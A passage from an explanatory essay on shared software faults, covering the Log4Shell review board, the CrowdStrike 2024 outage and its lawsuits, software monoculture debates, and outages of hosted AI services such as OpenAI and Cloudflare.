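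The board itself gave most weight to poor reporting. Many organisations did not record whether an intruder had used Log4j, and those that did rarely had to tell anyone. Congress passed a law in March 2022 requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents within 72 hours, but its detailed rules did not yet exist. The board relied on what nearly 80 organisations and individuals chose to tell it and did not reach some sectors, including medical devices and home networking equipment.

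Because incidents were poorly reported, the finding that exploitation was low overall is less certain than the finding that no major attack occurred. A power cut or a hospital shutdown is hard to hide, and US intelligence agencies told the board that their own analysis did not contradict its findings. But a quiet data theft could easily go unrecorded, as could an intruder who got in during December 2021 and waited. To estimate how many such cases there were, investigators would have had to examine a random sample of vulnerable servers, including those whose owners had noticed nothing.

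The predictions may also have been wrong. The experts knew that an enormous number of machines were vulnerable and easy to attack, but they couldn't tell from this how many attacks criminals would have the time or motive to carry out. Even if a gang could break into a thousand companies in a weekend, it would still have to negotiate each ransom separately.

### Vulnerable copies four years later

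The Cyber Safety Review Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and expected vulnerable copies of Log4j to remain in use for a decade or longer. Developers still appear to be adding new ones. Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk* (2025) reports that they downloaded Log4j from Maven Central nearly 300 million times in 2025, and that about 13% of those downloads, some 40 million, were of versions with the flaw. In the ten countries with the most developers, the share ranged from 8% to 29%.

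Developers were still downloading vulnerable versions of Log4j almost four years after safe ones became available. A developer who specified an old version in 2020 will keep downloading it until someone changes the instruction. Sonatype blames components that nobody looks at again once they work, indirect dependencies that nobody clearly owns, and security tools that list problems without showing which version to install. Companies also reward developers for new features more than for removing old libraries.

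Sonatype sells products that find and replace such components, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. The download figure can also overstate the risk, because an automated build system may fetch the same file many times a day, and some vulnerable copies end up in test programs or in places that no outside text can reach. But the figure also misses some of the risk, because a server set up in 2020 and never updated downloads nothing.

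Apache published a fix within days but could not install it on anyone's machine. The developer of an open-weight AI model has the same problem, and may not have a complete fix to offer.

### The end of the review board

The board that investigated Log4Shell no longer has any members. In January 2025, in the first week of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory boards, according to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025). The department's stated reason, in a memo quoted in SecurityWeek's *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*, was "eliminating the misuse of resources". The dismissals ended the board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese-linked campaign against American telephone networks.

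A month later a senior official said the department would bring the board back "at the right time". Four Democratic senators wrote in May 2025 to demand its return, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*. Hanson (2026) found the board still empty in November 2026, in *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant*.

Even when it had members, the board was weaker than the bodies that investigate air crashes. It could not choose its own cases or compel companies to give evidence. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who now chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, complained that nothing held members accountable for conflicts of interest. The board completed only three reviews, on Log4j, the hacking group Lapsus$ and a break-in at Microsoft. It never examined an accidental outage, although its founding rules did not limit it to attacks.

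Two bills would create a successor that covers AI as well as cybersecurity. Senator Ed Markey's bill, from September 2026, would make the board independent and let it compel evidence. The other, which Representatives Morgan Luttrell and Ritchie Torres introduced on 17 November, would put the board inside CISA. According to Hanson, both went to committee and will lapse if Congress does not pass them by 3 January 2027.

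## CrowdStrike: a faulty update sent to every machine at once

Unlike Apache, CrowdStrike could update its product on customers' machines itself, and it changed the detection rules several times a day. This let the company respond quickly to new attacks, but on 19 July 2024 it also let a faulty rule reach millions of computers in little more than an hour.

### A security product inside the Windows kernel

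CrowdStrike's main product, Falcon, protects PCs and servers against intruders. Its sensor, the part that runs on each computer, records what programs do, such as starting other programs or changing files, and compares this activity with patterns typical of attacks. If a program on a hospital computer starts overwriting thousands of files, the sensor can stop it.

Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, which controls the computer's memory and every other program. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that software in the kernel can see activity across the whole machine and block malicious programs and files. Kernel software can also load early during startup, before malware that tries to load ahead of the defences.

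The drawback is that a mistake in the kernel can stop the whole computer. If a word processor tries to read memory it isn't allowed to access, Windows closes only that program. Windows responds to the same error in kernel software by halting the computer and showing a blue error screen.

CrowdStrike updated the sensor in two ways. Changes to its code came in new versions, which went through the company's own tests and then a Microsoft certification programme. This was too slow to keep up with attackers, so CrowdStrike sent new detection rules separately, in small files called channel files. The rules were data that told the existing code what to look for, so a new rule did not need a new version of the sensor or a new certificate. Each version went through certification with the channel files current at the time, so the tests could not cover rules written later.

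### Twenty-one fields and twenty values

In February 2024, version 7.11 of the sensor introduced a template for rules about named pipes, which Windows programs use to pass data to one another. Attackers also use them to communicate with software they have planted on a victim's machine. The template had a fixed number of fields, and each rule supplied a pattern for every field. When a program created a named pipe, the sensor compared the pipe's details with those patterns.

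The template definition listed 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. For five months this did no harm, because every rule had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never had to read the 21st value.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules for named pipes, one of which had a specific pattern in the 21st field. To check it, the sensor needed a 21st value, but it had only 20. It read the memory just after the 20th and found a number that was not the address of any valid data. The code checked only that the number was not zero, so the sensor tried to use it as an address, and Windows crashed.

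CrowdStrike had several chances to catch the mismatch before then:

| Check | Why it missed the mismatch |
|---|---|
| Building the sensor | No step compared the number of fields in the definition with the number of values in the code |
| 12 automated test cases | The test rules all had a wildcard in the 21st field |
| Stress test of the template | The test rule matched any value |
| Earlier rules sent to customers | They all had a wildcard in the 21st field |
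| Content Validator, a program that checked new rules before release | It compared the rules with the definition, which listed 21 fields |

The automated tests, the stress test and the earlier releases all left the same case untested, so repeating them would not have helped. Similarly, a third identical pump adds little protection in the beta-factor model, because a shared cause can disable all three. The Content Validator worked differently, but it relied on the incorrect definition.

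Running the new rule on one ordinary computer would have exposed the fault. CrowdStrike had tested the template by running a sample rule, but did not test every later rule this way. It seems to have treated a new rule as a minor change to a system it had already tested. That was reasonable as long as no rule could make the code do something new, but a pattern in the 21st field did.

This account comes mainly from CrowdStrike, and the Cyber Safety Review Board did not check it. But CrowdStrike published the memory records from a crashed machine, which show 20 valid entries followed by an invalid one, and Microsoft had already published an analysis of the crash.

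### Seventy-eight minutes

According to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* (2024), the company released the faulty file at 04:09 UTC and corrected it at 05:27. The file could crash Windows machines that ran sensor version 7.11 or later and downloaded the file during those 78 minutes. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use it.

It was early afternoon in Sydney and just after midnight in New York. ITPro's *Shareholder lawsuit over 2024 CrowdStrike outage dismissed* says that the first reports came from Australia and that the trouble grew as companies elsewhere started work. Because a PC switched on after 05:27 would have received the corrected file, many of those arriving at work probably found computers that had been on overnight and had already crashed.

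The correction protected machines that were still running, but it could not fix most of those that had crashed, because the faulty file was still on their disks. When a machine restarted, the sensor loaded early, read the file and crashed Windows again, usually before the machine could download the replacement. Somebody had to start the computer in a recovery mode that did not load the sensor, and then delete the file. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes this as slow, laborious work that kept many organisations' systems down for hours or days.

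ITPro reports that 97% of the affected devices were thought to be working again by 24 July. CrowdStrike says that by 29 July the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been before the update, and that this number normally varies by about 1% from week to week. The 99% figure includes machines that never crashed, so the share of crashed machines still down could have been larger than 1%.

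Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. That share is a poor guide to the damage, because a home gaming PC counts the same as a server an airline needs to assign crews. Falcon is a product for organisations, so the crashes mostly hit machines that people needed for work.

The best-known estimate of the cost is $5.4 billion. It comes from Parametrix, a company that analyses cloud outages for insurers, and covers direct losses at the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, excluding Microsoft. Parametrix produced the figure with a model within a week of the outage, rather than by adding up losses the companies had reported. The estimate leaves out smaller firms, public bodies and companies in other countries, though people often quote it as a worldwide total.

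Delta Air Lines puts its loss at about $500 million, which would be more than 9% of the modelled loss for the whole Fortune 500. Delta recovered unusually slowly, so it may have lost far more than most companies. The modelled total may also be too low.

### Disruption at 759 hospitals

Some of the best evidence of the outage's effects comes from hospitals. Tully and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, were already scanning hospital networks over the internet to detect ransomware attacks, so they could compare the day of the outage and the two weeks after it with the two weeks before. Their study covers 2,232 American hospitals that used Epic's patient-record software.

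Every three hours, the researchers counted how many of each hospital's internet addresses responded. They recorded an outage if the count was at least two standard deviations below its level over the previous two weeks. Every two and a half hours, they also contacted the servers that let other software request patient records in a standard format called FHIR, and recorded any that did not answer as down.

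Immediately after the update, the scans detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 hospitals (34.0%). The address scans alone detected it at 460, the record-server scans alone at 206, and both at 93.

The record servers provide the stronger evidence that the update was responsible. The scans found an average of 6.0 failures a day in the two weeks before the outage, 128 on 19 July, and an average of 10.5 a day in the two weeks after. It is hard to think of another cause that would produce such a jump on that day. But the 299 hospitals in this group belonged to only 52 organisations, so a single failed server could add several hospitals to the count.

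The paper reports no comparison of the address scans with ordinary days. If the counts followed a normal distribution, about 2% of the 2,232 hospitals, or roughly 50, would fall more than two standard deviations below their usual level in any one scan by chance. The address scans found 553, so chance cannot explain most of them, but some of the 759 hospitals probably had unrelated problems or none at all.

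The researchers identified 1,098 affected services, and four of them tried to work out what each one did by visiting its web address and reading the code of its pages. They classed 239 services (21.8%) as patient-facing, including systems for viewing scans, portals where staff read patients' records, and fetal monitoring systems. Another 169, such as staff schedules and networked printers, supported hospital operations, and 58 supported research. The rest, more than half, were either irrelevant to patient care, such as donation pages, or impossible to identify.

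Most hospitals recovered the same day. Of the 553 hospitals that the address scans detected, 321 (58.1%) recovered within six hours, 189 took between six and 48 hours, and 43 (7.8%) took more than 48 hours. The paper calls the 321 and the 43 "services", but its percentages only make sense as shares of the 553 hospitals. For the 52 organisations whose record servers failed, the median outage was 5.1 hours. These times are approximate because the scans were hours apart.

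The study did not measure harm to patients. A hospital that loses its imaging system for four hours might postpone some imaging, send urgent cases elsewhere or manage with a backup, and a scan from the internet cannot show which of these happened. Tully and colleagues cite evidence that staff make more errors when working without their usual systems, but say there is little general data on what happens to patients.

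The scans could also miss real failures. They had trouble detecting services behind firewalls or on cloud companies' servers, and a crashed PC on a ward might not be visible from outside. The authors think hospitals with less sophisticated networks may be overrepresented. Nearly all the data comes from Epic's customers, so the 34% may not apply to other hospitals.

CrowdStrike called the study "junk science", according to Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*. The company objected that the researchers had not asked the hospitals whether the affected systems ran Windows, had CrowdStrike's software, or had actually been down. In the same statement, it acknowledged the outage's impact and apologised to those affected.

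The objection is fair for any particular hospital, and it makes the exact figure of 759 less certain. But it does not explain why record-server failures rose more than twentyfold on the day of the update. CrowdStrike knows which hospitals are its customers and when their sensors went offline, and it could improve the estimate by giving researchers those records without naming the hospitals.

### Why Delta took longer to recover

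Airlines that received the same faulty file recovered at very different speeds. According to AJC's *DOT drops investigation of Delta for CrowdStrike outage* (2026), most restored their computers after a few hours and their normal flight operations within a few days. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days, while United cancelled about 1,500.

ITPro reports that Delta cancelled 5,000 flights. That figure is easier to reconcile with the nearly 7,000 cancellations that Schneier on Security reported for all airlines, but most sources give about 7,000 for Delta alone. By either count, Delta cancelled at least three times as many flights as United.

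Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said his airline depended more on Windows than others did, according to Fortune (2024). He also said CrowdStrike had offered nothing beyond free consulting advice. CrowdStrike replied that its chief executive, George Kurtz, had contacted Bastian personally and received no answer. CRN's *5 Things To Watch In Delta's Lawsuit Against CrowdStrike* reports that CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's slow recovery on outdated computer systems and on its refusal of help.

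Both sides could be partly right. An airline that relies heavily on Windows has more machines to repair. ITPro says Delta had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. If each took 15 minutes, the job would have needed 10,000 hours, or 250 people working for a week. Old systems could then have prolonged the disruption after the servers were running again, because the airline still had to match crews with aircraft that were in the wrong cities. Offers of help would have been most useful if they included people who could repair machines on site.

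To find out which explanation mattered more, an investigator would need to know how many machines crashed at each airline, when staff repaired the last of them and when flights returned to normal. The US Transportation Department investigated why Delta took longer to recover than its competitors. Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown* reports that the department decided in November 2025 to close the investigation without a penalty and announced the decision the following June. In its statement, the department said that passengers had received prompt refunds and adequate help with baggage and disabilities, but it did not explain the slow recovery.

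### The lawsuits

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia state court on 25 October 2024. CrowdStrike filed its own suit the same day, claiming that Delta's negligence had caused the unusual number of cancellations, according to the magazine Security Management.

In May 2025, Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe ruled that Delta could pursue most of its case. Reuters' *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) reports that Delta can pursue its claim of gross negligence, which is more serious than ordinary carelessness. The judge dismissed a claim that CrowdStrike had misled Delta when it sold and renewed the contract. The ruling means that Delta's allegations could support a case if proven, not that they are true.

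Delta argues that testing the update on a single computer would have revealed the error, according to AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage*. CrowdStrike's analysis supports this, since the rule crashed a machine as soon as a program created a named pipe. The analysis also contradicts any suggestion that CrowdStrike did no testing. The court will probably have to decide whether it was grossly negligent to test the template thoroughly but not each rule.

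The two companies also disagree about what the update was. ITPro's *CrowdStrike prepares for battle as Delta given go-ahead for outage lawsuit* quotes Delta's allegation that CrowdStrike altered "kernel-level programming" and deliberately bypassed certification. CrowdStrike maintains that its rules are configuration data, which is technically correct. Delta can answer that data can be as dangerous as new code if it changes what kernel software does. Delta also says that it had not enabled automatic updates. A customer could have held back new versions of the sensor and still have received new rules, because CrowdStrike delivered the two separately.

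Even if Delta wins, it may not recover much. CrowdStrike argues that its contract with Delta and Georgia law both limit the damages. Ilia Kolochenko, a security executive and lawyer, told Security Management that most such contracts exclude or cap losses of this kind, so Delta might spend more on the case than it gets back. The claim of gross negligence could matter because courts are often unwilling to enforce a cap against such claims.

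CrowdStrike said in its financial report for the quarter ending in April 2026 that the two sides in Delta's suit were still gathering evidence. AJC reported in June 2026 that both companies' suits were pending.

CrowdStrike has done better against other plaintiffs. A federal judge dismissed a suit by airline passengers in June 2025. He found that the federal Airline Deregulation Act ruled out their claims, according to Computer Weekly's *Texas judge throws out second lawsuit over CrowdStrike outage*. An appeals court upheld the decision in May 2026. That September, a passenger asked the US Supreme Court to take the case, according to Curley (2026) in *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*. The judge who dismissed the passengers' suit also dismissed one by CrowdStrike's shareholders in January 2026, finding that they had not shown an intent to deceive investors.

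Delta itself faces claims from passengers, and a federal judge has let them revive some that the court had earlier dismissed, Caulder (2026) reports in *Delta Customers Get Green Light For Tweaked IT Outage Suit*.

Insurers have paid for some of the damage. According to Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026), seven insurers paid their shares of United's claim, and United is suing an eighth, Homesite, for the remaining $5 million.

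CrowdStrike's own costs look small beside its customers' losses. In the quarter to April 2026, it recorded $18.1 million in outage-related expenses after insurance, and it describes its settlement offers to customers as immaterial. Customers have not left in large numbers, and their prepayments for services not yet delivered were 25% higher at the end of April 2026 than a year earlier. A large award to Delta would shift more of the loss to CrowdStrike, but so far customers and their insurers appear to have borne most of it.

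### Changes to Falcon and Windows

CrowdStrike started repairing the sensor within days. It changed the code to supply all 21 values and added a check that stops the sensor from reading past the end of the list. Either change would have prevented the crash. The company also began running every new rule before release and testing every template with a specific pattern in each field. It hired two outside firms to review the sensor's code.

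These measures deal with faults much like the one in July. Staged rollout, which sends an update to a small group first and to wider groups only if nothing goes wrong, also protects against faults nobody has thought of. CrowdStrike now runs new rules on test machines, then releases them to successively larger groups of customers' machines. After each step it waits and checks for crashes, false alarms or slow performance, and can withdraw the rule if it finds any.

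A staged rollout would have worked well in July 2024. Windows programs create named pipes in normal use, so machines in the first group would have started crashing almost at once, and CrowdStrike would have seen their sensors go offline. The damage would have depended on the size of that group and how long the company waited before updating the next one.

Staged rollout delays some customers' protection against new attacks. The July rules were meant to detect named pipes that attackers had recently begun to use, and the last group of customers would have waited longest for them. CrowdStrike's customers can now choose where and when to install new rules, so each can weigh the risk of a faulty update against the risk of an attack. A hospital might accept new rules immediately on a few office PCs and later on the servers that hold patient records. But a customer that waits is relying on others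 to install the rules first, and if every customer waited, they would all get the rules late and still discover any fault at the same time.

In November 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that other security companies in its partner programme must release all product updates in stages too, and monitor the results. It also announced Quick Machine Recovery, a feature for remotely repairing computers that cannot start normally. The feature might have saved technicians from visiting many of the machines that crashed in July 2024.

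A more ambitious change is to move security products out of the kernel. Microsoft (2025) said it would give selected partners a private preview in July 2025 of a Windows platform for security products that run like ordinary programs. Redmond Channel Partner (2025) reported that the partners included CrowdStrike and competitors such as Bitdefender, ESET and SentinelOne. Eric Geller of the news site Cybersecurity Dive calls the collaboration unprecedented. Microsoft's current page on the project still lists the move among its measures, but a private preview is far from general release.

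If a security product outside the kernel had the same fault, Windows could close the product and keep running. The hospital would still have access to its patient records, although the computer would be less well protected until the product restarted. Products outside the kernel may also be less able to detect malware that starts early or runs in the kernel itself. CrowdStrike wrote in August 2024 that Windows needed significant work before a robust security product could run without any kernel software.

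If most rival products came to depend on the new Microsoft platform to monitor activity on a computer, a fault in the platform could also stop several of them from detecting that activity at once.

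## What decides how far a shared fault spreads and how long it lasts

A shared fault does the most damage when it reaches many organisations before anyone stops it and those organisations are slow to recover. Y2K, Log4Shell and the CrowdStrike crash differed widely in how far they spread and how long recovery took.

| | Y2K | Log4Shell | CrowdStrike |
|---|---|---|---|
| What organisations shared | The habit of storing years as two digits | A logging library | A security product and its detection rules |
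| What set off the failures together | A date | Public disclosure of the flaw | An update |
| Warning | Years | About two weeks for Apache, none for most users | None |
| Could people see the fault? | Often, but some wrong results looked normal | Rarely, because many organisations kept no record of break-ins | Yes, Windows crashed |
| Who could repair it | The owner or supplier of each program | Apache fixed the library, but suppliers and users had to install the fix | CrowdStrike withdrew the file, but customers had to repair crashed machines |
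| How long repair took | Years of work before 2000, then often days or weeks for what still failed | 16 days from the first report to the first fix; some copies still vulnerable after four years | 78 minutes to withdraw the file, then hours or days for most machines |

In *It Is Time to Act*, the security specialist Dan Geer (2024) argues that engineers should aim for "no silent failure", because nobody can limit damage they don't know about. The CrowdStrike crashes were obvious, and the company withdrew the file within 78 minutes. The Sheffield laboratory's Y2K fault affected a single program, but it lasted four months because the results looked normal.

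Repair times are harder to compare than they appear in the table. ITPro seems to have misread a figure when it reported that 97% of affected devices were working by 24 July. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) gives 97% as the share of all the company's Windows sensors that were online, compared with before the update. This figure and the later one of 99% both include machines that never crashed.

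### A rough formula for the damage

The comparison suggests a simple formula:

damage ≈ organisations relying on the component × share exposed before the fault is stopped × loss per hour × hours to recover

An organisation counts as exposed once the fault reaches it, for example when its computers download the faulty file. The loss per hour is the average for one exposed organisation.

Some of the numbers for CrowdStrike appear in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *An Outage Strikes* (2025), the record of a hearing in September 2024. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, testified that 298 of the Fortune 500 were customers. Representative Eric Swalwell cited Parametrix's estimates that the outage affected 25% of the Fortune 500, or 125 companies, and cost $5.4 billion. On these figures the fault reached about 42% of CrowdStrike's customers on the list and cost each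 of them $43 million on average:

298 × 0.42 × $43 million ≈ $5.4 billion

Parametrix's $43 million estimate does not separate the loss per hour from the hours to recover. Delta's case suggests how much recovery time matters. It lost about $500 million over five days, or about $100 million a day. At that rate, recovering in two days would have saved it about $300 million.

For Y2K, the number of organisations mattered most. Nearly every large organisation had programs to check, and repairing one company's own payroll program did not help another. Most of the cost came from repairs made before 2000, which the formula leaves out. Those repairs reduced the share exposed, though Quiggin and the Senate committee disagree about how much damage they prevented.

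Recovery time was the largest factor for Log4Shell, because organisations had to find the library before they could replace it. But a vulnerable server causes no loss until an attacker breaks in, so for Log4Shell the formula must also include the chance of a successful attack. That chance is largely unknown because of poor reporting.

In the CrowdStrike outage, the share of customers exposed to the faulty update was decisive. Meyers confirmed that the company had sent it to all customers in one session. Losses per hour were also high, and Delta fared worse than other airlines because it took longer to recover.

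The factors also affect one another. When more organisations stop at once, each waits longer for the same technicians, so doubling the share of organisations exposed can more than double the damage.

### What a staged rollout would have changed

In their Schneier on Security essay on the outage, Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier suggest that CrowdStrike should have sent the update to 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. If it had gone first to 1% of the 8.5 million machines that crashed, and CrowdStrike had noticed the fault before updating the next group, about 85,000 machines would have crashed. If CrowdStrike had noticed only after reaching 10%, about 850,000 would have crashed.

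Releasing updates in stages delays protection against new attacks. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw the faulty file. If it needed as long to find a fault in a small group, it would have to wait at least 78 minutes before releasing the update to each larger group. With two such waits, the last customers would receive every update at least 156 minutes late. Meyers said the company released 10 to 12 of these updates a day. If it spaced them evenly, it would release one every 120 to 144 minutes, so the last group would always be at least one update behind.

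Raghavan and Schneier say a careful staged release of complex software can take months. Detection rules would be of little use by then, so CrowdStrike has to wait less between stages and accept a greater chance of missing a fault that develops slowly.

Which machines are updated first also matters. Meyers recommended updating test systems early and critical systems later. If the first 85,000 machines were office PCs set aside for testing, the damage would fall by much more than 99%. But test machines may not do everything that a hospital's servers do, so some faults would appear only in later groups.

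Staging also fails to catch a fault that the update itself does not trigger. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes a Google Cloud outage in which new code had passed a region-by-region rollout because the faulty part ran only after a later policy change. Similarly, CrowdStrike already released its sensor's code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The code that supplied only 20 values reached customers this way in February, but it caused no crashes then because no rule used the 21st field.

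Releasing software in stages could not have prevented Y2K failures. A supplier could have released a payroll program to one customer at a time in 1995, and every copy would still have reached 2000 on the same night. Staging would not have prevented Log4Shell either, because the faulty version had been in use for years and attackers could try to exploit every copy as soon as they knew about the flaw.

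Staged rollouts still address a large class of failures. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (2026) cites industry reports that configuration changes and new releases are the largest category of outage triggers at cloud providers. It adds that the checks have to suit the stage of the rollout. For example, engineers can compare updated machines with a control group only while some machines have not received the update.

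Staggering security fixes is less clearly helpful, because machines patched later stay vulnerable longer. *Mean Time to Remediate Is Not a Fielding Model* (2026), which models patching schedules, found that staggering stabilised one borderline case and destabilised another.

### Market share and critical work

The machines that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage were less than 1% of all Windows machines. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) attributed the wide effects to CrowdStrike's use by enterprises that run many critical services. CrowdStrike's customers included about 60% of the Fortune 500. Its share of the market for endpoint security, the protection of PCs, servers and similar devices, was 17.7% in 2023, so a regulator looking only at market share would see a competitive market.

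The formula shows why a fault that stops only a small share of machines can still cause large losses. If a fault stops 10 million home PCs and each owner loses $1 an hour, the total loss is $10 million an hour. If another fault stops 10,000 servers at airlines and hospitals, and each failed server loses them $5,000 an hour, the total is $50 million an hour, even though only a thousandth as many machines failed.

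### The argument against monocultures

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003), the best-known warning about uniform software, observed that Windows made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States in 2002. Nearly all computers therefore had the same flaws, so a worm, a malicious program that copies itself between computers, could exploit the same flaw on almost any computer it reached.

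The paper distinguishes redundancy from diversity. Spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that works on the spares too. Protecting against such an attack requires diversity, meaning computers of different kinds. The paper argues that customers could not achieve this alone, because Microsoft had tied its programs together so tightly that it was hard to stop using any of them. It proposes that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a critical industry or in government.

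A trade group critical of Microsoft published the paper, so readers had reason to check its claims about the company. The paper's general argument does not depend on those claims, and it also applies to faults that, unlike worms, do not need to spread from one customer's computer to another. The Y2K fault was already present on each machine, and the CrowdStrike fault came from the supplier.

Raghavan and Schneier argue that companies accept the risk because spare systems and slow releases cost money now, while other people bear most of the cost of a failure. They want regulators to require ongoing failure testing, and cite Netflix's Chaos Monkey as an example. This tool deliberately causes failures so that engineers learn to build systems that survive them.

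CrowdStrike could have learned from an earlier failure at Symantec, a competing security company. At the hearing, Swalwell recalled that a faulty Symantec update had crashed Windows computers in 2007. Symantec then began releasing updates in stages, added a way to restore computers automatically, and moved code out of the kernel. CrowdStrike did not release its detection rules in stages until after its own outage 17 years later.

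Roslyn Layton argued in ProMarket in 2024 that the market was already correcting the problem, because CrowdStrike's share price had fallen by a quarter and Delta had hired lawyers to recover its losses. Later evidence favours Raghavan and Schneier, since customers have stayed, CrowdStrike's own costs have been small, and Delta's claim is still unresolved.

### The case for standard parts

Schneier, who co-wrote the paper, later criticised it in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He points out that computers running the same software still differ in settings, networks and other defences. The Storm worm infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. He also thinks one operating system managed by experts is safer than two managed by people who know each less well.

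His other objection is that two systems are little better than one, and that a mixed network can be attacked through any of its parts. Whether he is right depends on what an attacker can reach after breaking into one part. Suppose each operating system has a 10% chance of being successfully attacked in a year, independently of the other. A company that uses one system has a 10% chance of losing all its computers. If it divides them equally between two systems, it has an 18% chance of losing exactly half and a 1% chance of losing all. The average loss is the same, but the worst case is a tenth as likely. But if breaking into either half lets the attacker reach everything, the chance of losing all the computers rises to 19%.

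Variety also costs money. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Dave Aucsmith replies to Geer that an airline standardises its aircraft to save on purchasing and maintenance, rather than flying as many types as possible in case a design defect grounds one of them. The comparison works for a single airline, but if every airline flew the same aircraft, a defect could ground them all, and no airline's own accounts would include the full cost. In The New Republic's *Why the Tech Industry Refuses to Learn From Disastrous Outages*, Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, says that standardisation has substantial benefits and that reducing the risk of concentration will probably require government action.

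Another proposal is to keep one product but make its copies differ automatically. In *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, Birman and Schneider (2009) call a monoculture combined with automated diversity a sensible defence. One method places parts of a program at different memory addresses on each computer, so that an attack relying on a fixed address works on few of them. eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft planned to add this kind of diversity to Windows Vista.

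Automated diversity, such as rearranging a program's memory, is better suited to flaws that attackers exploit by corrupting that memory. It would not have stopped any of the three faults. A program with the Y2K fault would still have subtracted 65 from 00. Log4Shell used a feature that worked as its developers had written it, and CrowdStrike's sensor would still have looked for a value that was not there.

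### How the arguments fit the three faults

Y2K provides evidence both for and against variety among programs. Variety did not prevent the shared fault, though it probably made a simultaneous collapse less likely. It also made the repair far more expensive, because a company with its own program had no supplier to correct it and had to search the code itself.

Many organisations would still have been exposed to Log4Shell if developers had used a wider range of logging libraries. Suppose a hospital uses 50 products and each has an independent 10% chance of containing Log4j. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5%. If half of the developers who used Log4j had chosen another library, the chance for each product would fall to 5%, but the hospital would still have a 92% chance of using at least one vulnerable product. It would have fewer copies to repair, but it would also have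 to watch for flaws in the other library.

The case for standard parts depends on repairs reaching the people who need them. Apache's fix was the same for everyone, but it had to pass through the suppliers of thousands of different products. CrowdStrike's customers all had to delete the same file, so the company could automate the repair. Meyers testified that most of the recovery came after it did so, which was on 22 July according to the company's written statement. Hospitals may have been an exception, since most of the affected hospitals that Tully and colleagues detected had recovered by then.

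A limit on market share would have done little to contain the CrowdStrike outage unless it applied to the right product. Linux and macOS computers kept working, so a 50% limit on Windows in critical industries could have spared many machines. The same limit on security products would probably not have affected CrowdStrike, because its overall share was far below 50%, though its share among airlines or hospitals may have been higher.

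Rosenzweig (2021) argues in *The Cyber Monoculture Risk* that the risk is manageable for most systems but threatens national security when it affects government systems. A hospital could apply the same reasoning by keeping a few computers with a different operating system and security product to read the records doctors need in an emergency, without buying two of everything.

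## Hosted AI models: outages, withdrawals and updates that reach every user

A hospital usually cannot keep a spare copy of a hosted model the way it can keep spare computers. When a doctor wants a draft discharge letter, the hospital's program sends the patient's notes to the model provider's API, the connection that lets other companies' software use the model. The request may first pass through a network company that filters out attacks. The provider then checks the hospital's account and routes the request to a group of machines that may belong to a cloud company. Serving software on those machines runs the model on the notes and sends back the draft letter.

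A fault in any part of a hosted AI service can affect every customer whose requests pass through that part. If the network, login system or machines stop, customers get no response. If the serving software malfunctions or the provider installs a new version of the model, customers still get a response, but it may be different. The provider can also withdraw the model while all the equipment still works.

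### When the network or the machines stop

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, had an outage of more than 15 hours in June 2025. It traced the outage to a routine daily update of the operating system on the servers that run its models. The update restarted a network program, which conflicted with another program and deleted the servers' network routes, leaving the servers on but unreachable.

Errors peaked at about 35% of requests in ChatGPT and 25% in the API. Engineers received alerts immediately, but they had no emergency tool for reconnecting the servers and had to reinstall the software on them. OpenAI later turned off automatic daily updates on the servers.

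On 23 July 2026 the trouble started outside the company. OpenAI (2026) blamed failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic in and out of one region. Services had begun to recover when the provider's automatic defences against floods of malicious traffic disrupted the network again. The outage lasted 6 hours and 42 minutes. A problem with logins and several ChatGPT features on 11 November went on for about 10 hours, according to a tracking site cited in International Business Times' *ChatGPT Down?*

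Products that share a login system can fail together. On 25 July 2026, an incompatible configuration update disrupted OpenAI's internal login service. OpenAI (2026) reported errors in ChatGPT, the API and its programming tool Codex during two periods totalling 85 minutes.

Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites, so a fault there can affect many of them at once. On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions produced duplicate entries in a file that helps its software recognise bots. The software could hold 200 entries and crashed when it read a file with more. Like CrowdStrike's detection rules, the file was data that the existing code could not handle, and Cloudflare sent it to its whole network within minutes to keep up with attackers.

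Cloudflare was making the permission change gradually, but this did not limit the damage (Cloudflare, 2025). Every five minutes, a query ran on either an updated or an old part of the database and generated a new file, which went to every machine whether it was good or bad. The network repeatedly failed and recovered, which led engineers to suspect an attack.

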